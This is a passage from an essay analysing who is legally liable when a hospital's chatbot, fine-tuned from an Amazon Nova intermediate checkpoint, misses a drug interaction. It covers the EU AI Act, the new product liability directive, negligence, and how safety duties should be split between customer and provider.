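The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models probably wouldn't make the hospital a provider of the model. If the checkpoint had 30 billion active parameters, training on the clinical notes would take 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, far below the lower fallback threshold. But the hospital would also have built an AI system, the Act's term for a complete application, which is subject to separate rules. Software that advises individual patients on treatment often counts as a medical device. If the device needs an outside safety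 assessment, the Act classes the AI system as high-risk and requires its provider to manage risks, check the training data and allow for human oversight.

Those rules would fit this case well because they depend on what the system is for, regardless of how much computing it took to build. But they would come too late for this patient. The Act as first adopted applies them to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this by up to another year. Medical-device law already applies, although it exempts some devices that hospitals make for their own use.

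The patient's best claim would be for compensation under the new directive, which makes the hospital a manufacturer because it developed the chatbot, even if only for its own use. A medical chatbot that misses a well-known drug interaction doesn't provide the safety that patients are entitled to expect. The patient wouldn't have to show whether the fault came from the clinical notes, the fine-tuning or Amazon's original data. Even if an outsider had planted the advice in the archive, which can be very hard to trace, the hospital would still owe the patient full compensation.

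The hospital could argue in its defence that the chatbot only provided information. In 2021, the Court of Justice considered a similar argument about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The argument is probably weaker for a chatbot, because the new directive treats the software itself as a product, and this software was built to answer individual patients' medical questions.

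The patient could also sue Amazon as the manufacturer of a defective component. Amazon would answer that it sold the checkpoint as unfinished and that the defect arose from the hospital's design. The hospital could respond that Amazon supplied half the training mix and authorised the whole process. If the court held both liable, the patient could collect the full damages from Amazon, which could then use its contract to recover the money from the hospital. The directive guarantees that the patient has someone solvent to sue, but the hospital would probably still pay in the end.

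The patient could also bring an ordinary negligence claim, which would depend mainly on whether the hospital tested the chatbot on common drug interactions before launching it. A safety benchmark from AWS wouldn't settle that, because a model can refuse every request for help making a weapon and still give wrong information about warfarin.

### Should the customer or the provider carry the duties?

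One argument for holding the customer responsible is that it knows its data and users best. Only the hospital has read its clinical notes and knows that frightened patients will use the chatbot at night, when no doctor is available. It also chose the checkpoint and the share of safety data. If it expects to pay for mistakes, it has a good reason to test for them. Making Amazon responsible for every answer could push it to inspect private archives or stop selling early checkpoints, and honest customers would lose a useful service.

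Amazon, on the other hand, knows things the hospital can't find out: what went into Nova's original training, which dangers Amazon's safety training covers, and how the checkpoint will behave without it. Amazon also profits from selling a model it knows to be unfinished, and it can fix a problem for every customer at once. For example, one software update could stop customers from accidentally dropping the safety data. Without that update, hundreds of customers would each have to notice the problem.

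Making the customer pay also works badly for the worst harms. A hospital can insure itself against a drug error, but it couldn't compensate the victims of a biological attack carried out with help from its model, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent such an attack. The hospital's knowledge of its patients would also be of little use in preventing one. Prevention depends on refusal training, filters and tests of dangerous knowledge, all of which Amazon is better able to provide.

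Each party's duties should therefore depend on the type of harm. The customer should test the answers that depend on its own data and field, and keep the records that an investigation would need. The provider should disclose how much computing went into the original model, include safety data unless the customer deliberately removes it, and test for catastrophic misuse before hosting a model trained from an intermediate checkpoint. AWS already supplies safety benchmarks to its customers, and could require a minimum score before deployment without reading private data such as patient notes.
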